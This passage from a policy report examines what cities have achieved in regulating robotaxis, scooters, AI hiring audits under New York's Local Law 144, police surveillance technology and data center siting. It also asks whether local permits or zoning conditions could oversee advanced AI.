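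"Imminent hazard" was a fair description even without a collision, because a construction worker has little protection from a car that has passed the cones, and the same failure had returned after a recall meant to fix it. The problem was not apparent from Waymo's overall crash record. The company's reported collisions of any kind in California fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, even though its cars drove more miles (Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

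Before its cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no deadline for its review. By November 30, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Its cars were still off the freeways that day (Planetizen, *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?*, 2026).

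The DMV had held the power to restrict part of a permit for less than seven months when it issued the freeway order. That power let it remove the dangerous part of Waymo's service and leave the rest running, whereas with Cruise it had to choose between a voluntary deal and a full suspension.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

| What went wrong | Who noticed | What happened, and when | Did behavior change? | Who held the decisive power? |
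|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooters without permits, San Francisco, 2018 | Residents and city staff | Permit law took effect after about ten weeks | Yes, all three companies withdrew | City |
| Robotaxis parked illegally, San Francisco | Parking officers | Tickets throughout | No, tickets kept rising | City, for fines only |
| Cruise's incomplete account, 2023 | Another agency, which told the DMV | Suspension about three weeks after the crash | Yes, driverless service ended | State |
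| Robotaxis stalled in the outage, 2025 | Drivers, police and fire crews | New state law after nine months | Partly, since a software update came before new jams on July 4 | State |
| Robotaxis in freeway work zones, 2026 | Waymo, police and people with phones | Waymo's pause after five weeks, state restriction after seven months | Not lastingly after the first pause; too early to tell after the second | State |

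People on the street noticed most of these problems, often before any regulator had useful data. A stalled car or a scooter across a sidewalk is easy to see and photograph. The exception is the early freeway entries, which Waymo was reviewing by April 20. But the company took another four weeks to pull its cars off freeways, and more of them entered construction zones in the meantime.

Company data would therefore have helped most in April. If Waymo had been required to report each construction zone entry to the DMV within a day or two, the state could have restricted freeway driving before the May incidents. Such a rule would produce some false alarms, but six entries in nine days is a clear enough pattern.

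The speed of enforcement affected operators less than what they stood to lose. San Francisco's parking officers respond faster than any state agency, but the number of tickets Waymo received kept rising. The scooter companies and Cruise changed course when they lost access to the streets. San Francisco could take that access away from scooter companies, but only the state could take it away from robotaxi operators.

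### What a fine costs a robotaxi company

Robotaxis are probably exempt from San Francisco's 2019 ordinance on new devices, but its maximum fine of $1,000 a day per violation is useful for judging how a typical city fine would affect a large operator.

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard. Assuming an average fare of $20, the company took in about $1.02 million a day and would earn back a $1,000 fine in about 85 seconds. At $10 a ride, it would take less than three minutes.

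The first freeway pause gives a rough idea of what a partial restriction costs an operator. Waymo averaged about 315,000 rides a week in California in June, when its cars were off the freeways all month. That was 15,400 below April's weekly peak and about 42,000 below September's weekly average. At $20 a ride, the difference is between $44,000 and $120,000 a day in fares.

| Penalty | Approximate cost per day | Share of daily California revenue |
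|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1,000 a day | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| San Francisco parking tickets, January 2025 to July 2026 | $1,700 | 0.2% |
| Freeway restriction | $44,000 to $120,000 | 4% to 12% |
| Suspension of all California service | $1.02 million | 100% |

A 30-day suspension would cost about $30.6 million in revenue, equal to 84 years of daily $1,000 fines. These are estimates of lost fares, and lost profit would be smaller because parked cars need less charging, cleaning and remote help. The freeway estimate is also uncertain because demand changes with the season and Waymo's fleet was growing. Even with these caveats, a suspension would cost far more than a fine.

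The same fine could badly hurt a small operator. San José had 35 delivery robots in the summer of 2026. If each made ten deliveries a day at $5 each, the fleet would bring in $1,750 a day, and a $1,000 fine would take more than half of a day's revenue. A fixed fine is therefore hardest on the companies whose machines can do the least damage.

San Francisco avoided this problem with scooters by fining operators $100 a day for each scooter. A scooter that made three trips a day at $3 each would earn $9, so an operator would lose money on every scooter it left out. A similar fine for every robotaxi with a known fault would grow with the fleet and give the company a reason to fix the fault quickly. California cities would need the state's permission to impose this fine.

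How well a penalty deters an operator also depends on how likely the operator thinks it is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all California service for a day costs Waymo about as much, on average, as a guaranteed $1,000 fine. So even an unlikely suspension should matter more to the company than any fine a city has imposed on it. But a full suspension strands tens of thousands of riders a day, which makes regulators reluctant to use it, as the DMV was with Cruise in August 2023. The freeway restriction is a more believable threat because the state can impose it without shutting down the whole service.

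## What have cities achieved when they regulate AI software?

A city can't impound AI software the way it can a scooter, so it has to regulate the software through organizations it has authority over, such as employers, the police department or its own purchasing office. New York City has tried hardest to regulate the software that private companies use, but few companies have visibly complied. Cities have had more success with their own departments, although police have sometimes found ways around the rules.

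### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring software checked for bias every year. The City Council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two delays. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software.

The law covers employers and employment agencies that hire or promote people for jobs in the city, including remote jobs that report to a New York office. It applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says this happens when an employer relies on the software's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

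An employer that gives the score exactly as much weight as the interview is therefore exempt. Two companies can lease identical software, and only one will need an audit. Each company decides whether the law applies to it, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision.

A covered company must hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The notice must list the characteristics the software assesses and explain how to request an alternative, but the company doesn't have to grant the request unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

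New York regulates employers because it has little power over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers lease their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors have direct access to the code and training data. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

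### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how different groups fare. For software that picks candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose the software advances 250 of 500 men and 168 of 400 women. The rates are 50 and 42 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

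Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software, though it might face a lawsuit under other laws.

The auditor has to report how many applicants didn't state their sex but leaves them out of the calculation, which can change the ratio. Suppose there were another 100 such applicants and the software rejected all of them. If they were all women, the true selection rate for women would be 168 ÷ 500, or 33.6 percent, and the ratio would drop to 0.67.

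Software that scores candidates instead of picking them has a bigger problem. Here the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only the very top scorers. In this invented example, the published ratio looks perfect:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
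| Scored in the top 20 and got an interview | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The employer would publish the 1.0 and could lawfully leave out the 0.33.

### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The sample of 391 employers came largely from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it represents restaurants and warehouses less well. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

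These figures don't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The law also gives employers a reason to hide a bad audit. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a full year would cost at most $547,500. A company that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may help explain why only nine of the 386 ratios the Cornell team collected were below 0.8.

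*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours to find. Its results look worse for the software, with 53 percent of the audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, since a single report can contain dozens of ratios.

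In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they instead resembled the other applicants, 28 percent could have been. The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, often Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

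Some audits had little connection to the employer that posted them. Auditors may pool data from several companies that use the same software, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data if there isn't enough real data. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which are about equal across groups regardless of how the software works.

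Even a good audit probably wouldn't help many applicants. Cornell's students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per search, often without finding anything. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary from one of the study's partners, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits.

### The agency that was supposed to check

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings.

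DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but the complaints often didn't reach it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, operators misrouted 75 percent of the calls. Applicants rejected by a program rarely know they have anything to complain about, so DCWP will find few violations if most of the complaints they do make are misrouted.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff read the same audits more closely and found at least 17 possible violations, without needing access to anyone's software. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

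The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to fix how it routes complaints, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their software. A demonstration would be the closest thing to San Francisco's right to watch a robot being tested, although a company could choose flattering examples.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025, and no penalty seems to have become public since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that DCWP now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

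The New York City Council hasn't fixed the law's wording, though. Its *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which became law in January, only orders a study of how such software affects the city's own employees.

### New York's second attempt

In September 2026, Council Speaker Julie Menin introduced a much more ambitious set of bills. According to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026), the bills would require outside validation and a kill switch for AI systems sold in the city, make whistleblowers eligible for rewards, and let New Yorkers sue AI companies when tools with disabled safeguards harm them. Menin said the city regulates "everything from barber shops to nail salons" while AI faces very little regulation.

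The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objected that the validation bill could work as "a pre-deployment approval system" for ordinary office software as well as dangerous systems. In its testimony (Tomkowitz, 2026, in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*), the Chamber also complained that companies would have to meet standards nobody had written yet. *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), published by AlleyWatch, which covers New York startups, argues that a city permit system for AI tools would hurt startups most.

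Local Law 144 supports the complaint about missing standards. The city required audits without settling what auditors should examine, and some auditors examined random numbers. Validating a general-purpose AI model would be much harder than comparing the selection rates of men and women. The Chamber's suggestion of limiting the bill to high-risk uses would help, but only if the companies didn't decide which uses are high-risk.

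The council invited all its members to a hearing on October 5, where representatives of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta answered questions under oath. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that testified, none could say how likely an AI catastrophe was or confirm that their company had liability insurance for one. A city can evidently get AI companies to answer questions in public, which has some value even if these answers contained little information.

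At the same hearing, Levine represented an administration that puts more emphasis on enforcing existing laws (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, 2026). Starting with enforcement is sensible, given DCWP's record with hiring software.

In November the council passed a narrower rule that bans companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. New York was the second city to do this, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. Tissera (2026) reports in *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* that companies including Uber had argued against the ban.

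The pricing ban should be easier to enforce than Local Law 144. It prohibits the harmful conduct itself, so a company can't satisfy it by publishing a report. Inspectors can gather evidence without seeing any code, for example by requesting the same ride from several accounts at the same moment. They would still have to rule out innocent reasons for different prices, such as a fare change between requests.

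### Approving what the police may use

Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco have regulated their own agencies' surveillance technology, including many products that contain AI. Seattle adopted a strong version of its ordinance in 2017, Oakland followed in 2018 and San Francisco in 2019. In each city, a department generally needs approval from elected officials before acquiring or using a new surveillance technology, such as license plate readers.

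In Oakland, approval takes four steps:

1. The department writes an impact report and a proposed policy. The report explains how the technology works, where the department would use it, what it costs, how it could affect civil liberties and what the alternatives are.
2. The Privacy Advisory Commission, made up of volunteers, reviews both documents in public and makes a recommendation.
3. The City Council votes. To approve the technology, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs.
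4. The department reports each year on how it used the technology.

This process is much closer to a device permit than Local Law 144, because a department needs approval before it starts using a technology. But the department that wants the technology also writes the report, and it often depends on the vendor for technical facts. The council can also ignore its reviewers. In 2024 Seattle's council approved police cameras and a center for monitoring them, although most of its surveillance working group had declined to support the plan.

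With its 2019 ordinance, San Francisco also became the first American city to ban its agencies from using facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of faces. Oakland added a ban two months later. A ban is easier to apply than an impact report because nobody has to weigh benefits against drawbacks. But San Francisco had to amend its ban within months, when officials realized that city-owned iPhones could unlock by recognizing a face.

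Police also got around the bans by asking other agencies to do the searches. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. It also reported that a neighboring department had run at least 13 searches for police in Austin, Texas, which had its own ban.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then loosened the ban in 2022 to let police search for specific suspects in violent crimes and report those searches to the council. In 2025, the Washington Post found that for about two years officers had also received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras that scanned the faces of passersby. The police hadn't included these alerts in their reports. The superintendent paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

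Journalists uncovered these cases, not city reviewers. A council can refuse to buy a system, but it has trouble noticing when an officer emails a photograph to a colleague in the next city. The council could require police to log every outside request and have an independent auditor check the log against case files.

The bans still seem to have greatly reduced the use of facial recognition. New York's police, who had no ban, used it in at least 22,000 cases from 2016 to 2019, according to figures Amnesty International published. San Francisco has about a tenth of New York's population, so a similar rate would have meant roughly 2,200 cases in four years. The five known searches may not be all of them, but the true number would have to be hundreds of times higher for the ban to have made no difference.

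The approval process was easier to undo. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for at least a year before they submit a policy for approval. By the time supervisors vote, officers may already depend on the technology, as riders came to depend on scooters in Santa Monica.

### Questions for vendors and lists for residents

A city that buys AI software can demand information as a condition of the sale. San José's government began the GovAI Coalition in late 2023 to help public agencies do this together, and by 2025 the coalition had more than 850 member agencies. Its main purchasing tool is a standard fact sheet that agencies use to ask a vendor what the system does, what data it was trained on, how accurate it is, how the vendor tested it for bias and when it performs poorly.

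Sharing a form should help small cities most. A vendor can ignore a town of 20,000 people, but it has more reason to answer questions that hundreds of its customers ask in the same words. The coalition also publishes model contract terms that a city can use to make the vendor's promises binding.

The company that wants the sale still fills in the fact sheet, and a typical city has few people who could test its answers. A city would learn more by running the software on its own past cases before it signs a contract. No one seems to have published a count of the purchases that fact sheets have changed or stopped, so their effect is hard to judge.

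Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of their algorithms in September 2020, each with a handful of entries. An entry explains in plain language what a system does, what data it uses and how people supervise it. Helsinki's first entries included chatbots for residents, and Amsterdam's included software that helped inspectors look for illegal holiday rentals.

Registers list only what departments choose or remember to report. New York publishes a similar annual report under Local Law 35, and in 2026 state auditors criticized the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest report listed a record number of tools (City & State, 2026). A longer list may mean better reporting or simply more AI.

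Amsterdam learned much more from testing a system than from listing one. The city built Smart Check, a program to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. Early tests showed it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers adjusted it. In a live trial in 2023, the adjusted version was biased against different groups, including women and Dutch nationals, and the city abandoned it.

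Amsterdam could do this because it owned the program, had the applicants' data and could compare the results with its caseworkers' decisions. A New York employer's auditor often has none of these advantages. Amsterdam could also stop the project, and did so after spending a good deal of money on it.

### Are these laws worth having?

| | What could the city see? | What could it refuse? | Who checked? |
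|---|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring law | Audit summaries that employers posted | Nothing, though it could fine them | An agency that missed most of the possible violations |
| Surveillance ordinances | Reports by the departments that wanted the technology | Permission to acquire or use it | Volunteers, councils and journalists |
| Purchasing rules | Vendors' answers, plus any tests the contract allowed | The contract | Purchasing and technology staff |
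| Algorithm registers | Whatever departments listed | Nothing | Mostly the same departments |

Critics say laws like these produce paperwork, and so far that is largely true of Local Law 144. Employers paid for audits that few applicants could find, some audits measured nothing useful, and nobody can tell whether hiring became fairer.

The best defense of the law is that disclosure lets outsiders do work the city doesn't. Gerchick and colleagues could analyze 116 audits only because the law made companies publish them, and their criticisms are specific enough to guide a better law. Disclosure can also change what employers do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its hiring software for New York jobs to comply, although a single example doesn't show how common this was.

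Defenders also argue that a weak first law sets a norm that later laws can build on. Amsterdam's standard contract terms for buying algorithms became a basis for model clauses that European public buyers can use, and other American cities copied San Francisco's facial recognition ban. But cities can also loosen their rules later, as San Francisco's voters and New Orleans's council did.

New York could fix the worst flaw in Local Law 144 fairly cheaply by requiring every large employer to tell DCWP each year which hiring software it uses and, if it claims an exemption, why. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers file their audits with the agency, which would publish them all in one place. DCWP could then ask a random sample of the employers claiming exemptions to show how they use the scores.

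## Can cities influence advanced AI through control of land and buildings?

New York had to regulate hiring software through employers because it had little authority over the software companies. Local governments have more direct power over data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, because a company needs a site to build one. They have used that power to make data centers quieter and reduce their water use. As far as anyone can tell, this hasn't changed what the AI in those buildings learns or does.

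### How a data center gets approved

The developer first needs land zoned for the purpose. Some zoning codes treat a data center as ordinary industry, and the developer then needs little more than building permits. Elsewhere it has to ask for a rezoning or a conditional-use permit, which allows a particular use on a particular site after a public hearing. Officials can attach conditions to the permit, such as a noise limit at the property line or set hours for testing backup generators. (These are usually large diesel engines, and they tend to be the loudest and dirtiest equipment on the site.)

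A data center also needs water and power. Many cities run their own water systems and can refuse to extend a pipe to the site. They have less say over electricity, which usually comes from a state-regulated utility. Developers often want a tax break too, and a local government can ask for jobs or road repairs in return, but the state may be offering a much larger break. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research that puts the projected cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers at nearly $3.3 billion.

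A 2025 dispute in Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, shows the limits of these powers. In September, the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres for a data center that would serve Oracle and OpenAI. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate land use. The township settled the next month.

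The settlement allowed the project to proceed under certain conditions. The data center must use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water instead of evaporating it. Its noise can't exceed 55 decibels at the property line, about the level of a quiet conversation. The developer also agreed to pay about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects. The township had no say over the data center's 1.4-gigawatt electricity supply, which is more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. State regulators approved the power contracts in December and added conditions to protect other customers from the cost.

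Generators can involve another local agency. In July 2025 the health department in Shelby County, Tennessee, permitted 15 gas turbines at the Memphis data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after residents complained that the company was already running turbines without permits. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces the current opposition to data centers largely to Memphis.

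In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against annexing the site of a data center called Project Blue, which meant the project couldn't get city water. The vote protected Tucson's water supply but didn't stop the project. The developer switched to air cooling, which uses far less water but generally more electricity, and pursued the same site under county rules.

### About 500 pauses and bans

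A local moratorium on data centers usually has to serve a valid public purpose, avoid singling anyone out and stay within any time limit the state sets, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. Columbia's examples include Eagan, Minnesota, which adopted one in February 2026. Thompson and Richesin (2026) report in *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* that lawmakers in nine states had also proposed statewide moratoriums by that spring.

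The best recent count, by Scripps reporters, found that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban on data centers by early October 2026 (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). Two August counts were slightly higher, but they included restrictions that stop short of a ban. The Information found more than 500 jurisdictions with bans or restrictions, and Heatmap found more than 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states (Stan, *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*, 2026).

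Other counts are far lower. The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, though Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that the real number was probably higher.

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of data center, renewable energy and battery moratoriums, has the best-explained methods. Michael Bommarito used AI agents to collect about 4,400 ordinances, minutes and news articles from all 50 states. His dataset codes 348 moratorium texts against a list of 44 kinds of clause. It shows 173 new data center moratoriums in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, according to Davis and Olson (2026) in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*.

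Voters have been even tougher on data centers than councils have. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and 77 percent of all voters sided against data centers, Mahoney reports. Citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot. Voters in Monterey Park, California, had already approved a permanent ban with 88 percent of the vote, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

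Mahoney writes that voters in the other places either banned construction or halted planned projects. This probably overstates the legal effect, because the list of measures the article draws on, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes non-binding advisory questions.

### How much building has stopped?

Data Center Watch, a research project run by the firm 10a Labs, tracks local opposition to data centers and sells detailed reports on it. Its *Q1 2026* report lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* gives the next quarter's count as 45 projects worth $68 billion. The two quarters total 120 projects and $198 billion, although a project delayed in both may be counted twice.

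The research firm SemiAnalysis found a much smaller effect when it checked projects one by one. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoriums, but only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Those three projects equal about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expected to come online in 2027.

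These findings conflict less than they seem to. Data Center Watch covers every way that opponents can stop a project, including a council's refusal, while SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoriums. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that most of the projects in places with moratoriums already had legal protection or wouldn't need the blocked approval until the pause was over. Some governments also adopt restrictions before anyone has proposed a data center (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026), and a pause doesn't delay any projects if nobody plans to build there.

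Refusals seem to have more effect than pauses. Heatmap counted more than 50 cancelled data centers in roughly the first seven months of 2026, over twice the previous year's pace. Stan reports that about 71 percent of contested proposals failed in Michigan and 56 percent in Indiana. But a cancelled proposal may reappear in another county, so cancellations don't show how much computing capacity the country lost.

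### A drone lab in the Mission District

San Francisco has applied land-use law to research on autonomous delivery. In June 2025 DoorDash wrote to the city's zoning administrator about a 34,325-square-foot warehouse it had leased at 1960 Folsom Street, in the Mission District. The company planned to test autonomous delivery inside the warehouse and in a gated outdoor area, and expected to employ about 200 people there, according to The Potrero View. In August the administrator decided that the tests counted as a "laboratory use", which the zoning allowed.

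The site is in a production, distribution and repair district, the same kind of light industrial land where the city had decided in 2017 to allow delivery robot tests, and the only kind. The Teamsters union appealed the August decision. At an October hearing, Jim O'Sullivan, DoorDash's head of drone strategy, said that the flights would stay within the property and that the company wanted to learn how drones interact with equipment on the ground (Local News Matters).

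On December 16 the Board of Supervisors unanimously passed an interim zoning control written by Supervisor Jackie Fielder. For 18 months, companies need a conditional-use permit from the Planning Commission to use outdoor space in some of these districts as an engineering or development laboratory. The commission holds a hearing and decides whether the use is "necessary or desirable" for the neighborhood, Mission Local reports. The board also asked for a study of how companies use the districts, which could lead to permanent rules.

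Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, exaggerated when he wrote that the supervisors were trying to ban research and development in the city. DoorDash could still apply for a permit, and its representatives had said most testing would happen indoors. An early draft would have covered every laboratory in these districts, but Supervisor Bilal Mahmood's amendments exempted life science laboratories, among others.

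Fielder wanted to protect blue-collar workspace, which is a conventional purpose of zoning, but she also objected to the technology itself, saying that AI "is all about destroying jobs". Larissa Petrocelli, who has made furniture and metalwork in the Mission for 23 years, said that AI had greatly sped up the displacement of businesses like hers. A city can reserve industrial land for such businesses without deciding whether drones are good for society.

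The federal government controls the airspace, so San Francisco couldn't have written flight rules for DoorDash, but it could regulate the parking lot where the drones took off. This follows the distinction in the Monterey County oil case between where an industry operates and how it operates. Other AI research is harder for a city to regulate through land use, because engineers can train a language model from an ordinary office, on computers in another state, without doing anything outdoors that a planning commission could review.

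### Does the location of a data center affect the model?

Saline Township's conditions would be the same whether OpenAI used the building to train a dangerous model or a harmless one. Noise and water use depend on the machines and their cooling, and the same machines can train either model. The local campaigns are mostly not about the models. Voters in November were worried about electricity costs, local control and the pace of construction, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

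A company that can't build in one place can usually build in another. Training AI models suits remote sites particularly well because it doesn't require instant responses to users. Tilton (2026) reports in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that bans are mainly in metropolitan areas, while two thirds of new facilities are planned for rural areas. In January 2026 xAI announced a $20 billion data center in Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis.

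If enough places refused, though, companies would run short of computing power. They might then train smaller models or delay training. Supporters of a slower pace could reasonably argue that this would give safety research more time. But a shortage would affect careful and careless companies alike, and safety researchers need computing power too. It would also raise prices, which the richest companies could most easily afford. Companies might also reduce their free services before they cut back on training.

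States can cause such a shortage much more easily than cities can. New York froze environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for one year starting in July 2026. In September, Texas stopped issuing state environmental permits for data centers. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, close to 30 percent of it in Texas, and consider a long Texas freeze the biggest risk to that forecast. Texans have since elected Gina Hinojosa as governor, who called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections.

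State and federal governments can also take siting decisions away from a town. Related Digital's lawsuit relied on a Michigan statute that stops local governments from completely excluding a land use with a demonstrated need. Bommarito found that by April 2026 several legislatures were considering laws to preempt local moratoriums. President Trump has also signed orders to speed up data center construction. Pennsylvania, by contrast, made local consent a precondition for state permits, according to McGuireWoods.

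Local pressure has changed how developers behave. Barkin and colleagues report that Amazon and Google have begun to drop the non-disclosure agreements that kept their plans secret from residents, and that some developers now offer credits toward household electricity bills. These concessions benefit residents, but they have nothing to do with how the models are trained or tested.

### Could a building permit require AI safety?

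A city might want to go further and approve a data center only if its users test their models for dangerous abilities. American land-use law makes this very difficult. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the state had let a family build a bigger house on condition that the public could walk along their beach. The state justified the condition by saying the house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The US Supreme Court struck down the condition because access for people already on the beach did nothing for the view from the road.

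This required connection between the condition and the harm is called the essential nexus. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the court added that the size of the demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects. Tigard, Oregon, had asked a store owner for land for a bike path. The city had estimated how much traffic her larger store would add, but said only that the path could offset some of it, and the court wanted better evidence that it would. Later cases extended these tests to demands for money and to conditions that a legislature sets for everyone.

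The tests cover cases where a government demands land or money, so a court might not apply them to a requirement to test software. But state zoning law generally limits permit conditions in a similar way, and cities have only the zoning power that states give them. The table shows how a court would probably treat some conditions on a data center.

| Condition | Local effect it addresses | Likely lawful? |
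|---|---|---|
| Test backup generators only on weekday afternoons | Noise and exhaust | Yes |
| Pay for a larger water main | The project's own water use | Yes, if the cost matches the use |
| Give the fire department a site plan and a 24-hour contact | Fire risk | Yes |
| Report peak electricity demand each month | Strain on local power lines | Probably |
| Report the largest AI models trained in the building | None that is specific to the site | Probably not |
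| Train no model until it passes a safety test | None that is specific to the site | Almost certainly not |

The building adds noise and traffic to the neighborhood, but it adds little or nothing to the risk that a dangerous AI model poses to residents. A city could reply that such a model would threaten its residents too, and that may be true, but the risk is worldwide, and they would face the same threat if the company trained the model a thousand miles away.

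The condition would also fall on the wrong company. In Saline Township a developer holds the land-use approval, while Oracle and OpenAI will use the computers. The developer may have no way to know what a customer is training, and a building inspector has none. A customer could also run the restricted part of its training elsewhere and use the Michigan building for the rest.

By bargaining with a developer, a city can get terms that it couldn't impose by regulation, particularly if it offers a tax break or a lease of city land. State law still limits what a city may trade, but a contract could plausibly include a promise that the main tenant will publish its safety evaluations. The city would need a site that the company badly wanted and lawyers to enforce the promise for years. Hundreds of other communities are still open to data centers, so most companies could find one that asked only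 for tax revenue and limits on generator noise.

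## Which parts of device permitting would work for advanced AI?

A city can't use a data center's building permit to control the models inside it, so to oversee advanced AI it would have to regulate how companies offer it and how people use it. Permits for robots and scooters are an obvious template. The comparison came up in New York's debate over Julie Menin's bills, but neither she nor AlleyWatch went through the permit conditions individually to see which would still work. No city appears to have licensed a general-purpose model, so the conclusions below are inferred from experience with robots, scooters and robotaxis.

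### What a permit depends on

San Francisco's scooter permits worked because the city knew who owned every scooter, could find it on a sidewalk, heard from residents when it caused trouble, and could take away the street access the companies needed. It also helped that early mistakes, though they injured people and blocked sidewalks, did limited enough harm for the city to change its rules and try again.

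A permit is much weaker if even one of these five conditions isn't met. San Francisco knows who runs its robotaxis, can find the cars and gets calls when they stall, but the state controls their access to the streets. New York can identify employers and fine them under Local Law 144, but rejected applicants can't see how the hiring software affected them.

The companies that develop advanced AI are easy to identify, because few can afford the computing power. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and a city may have no operator to license.

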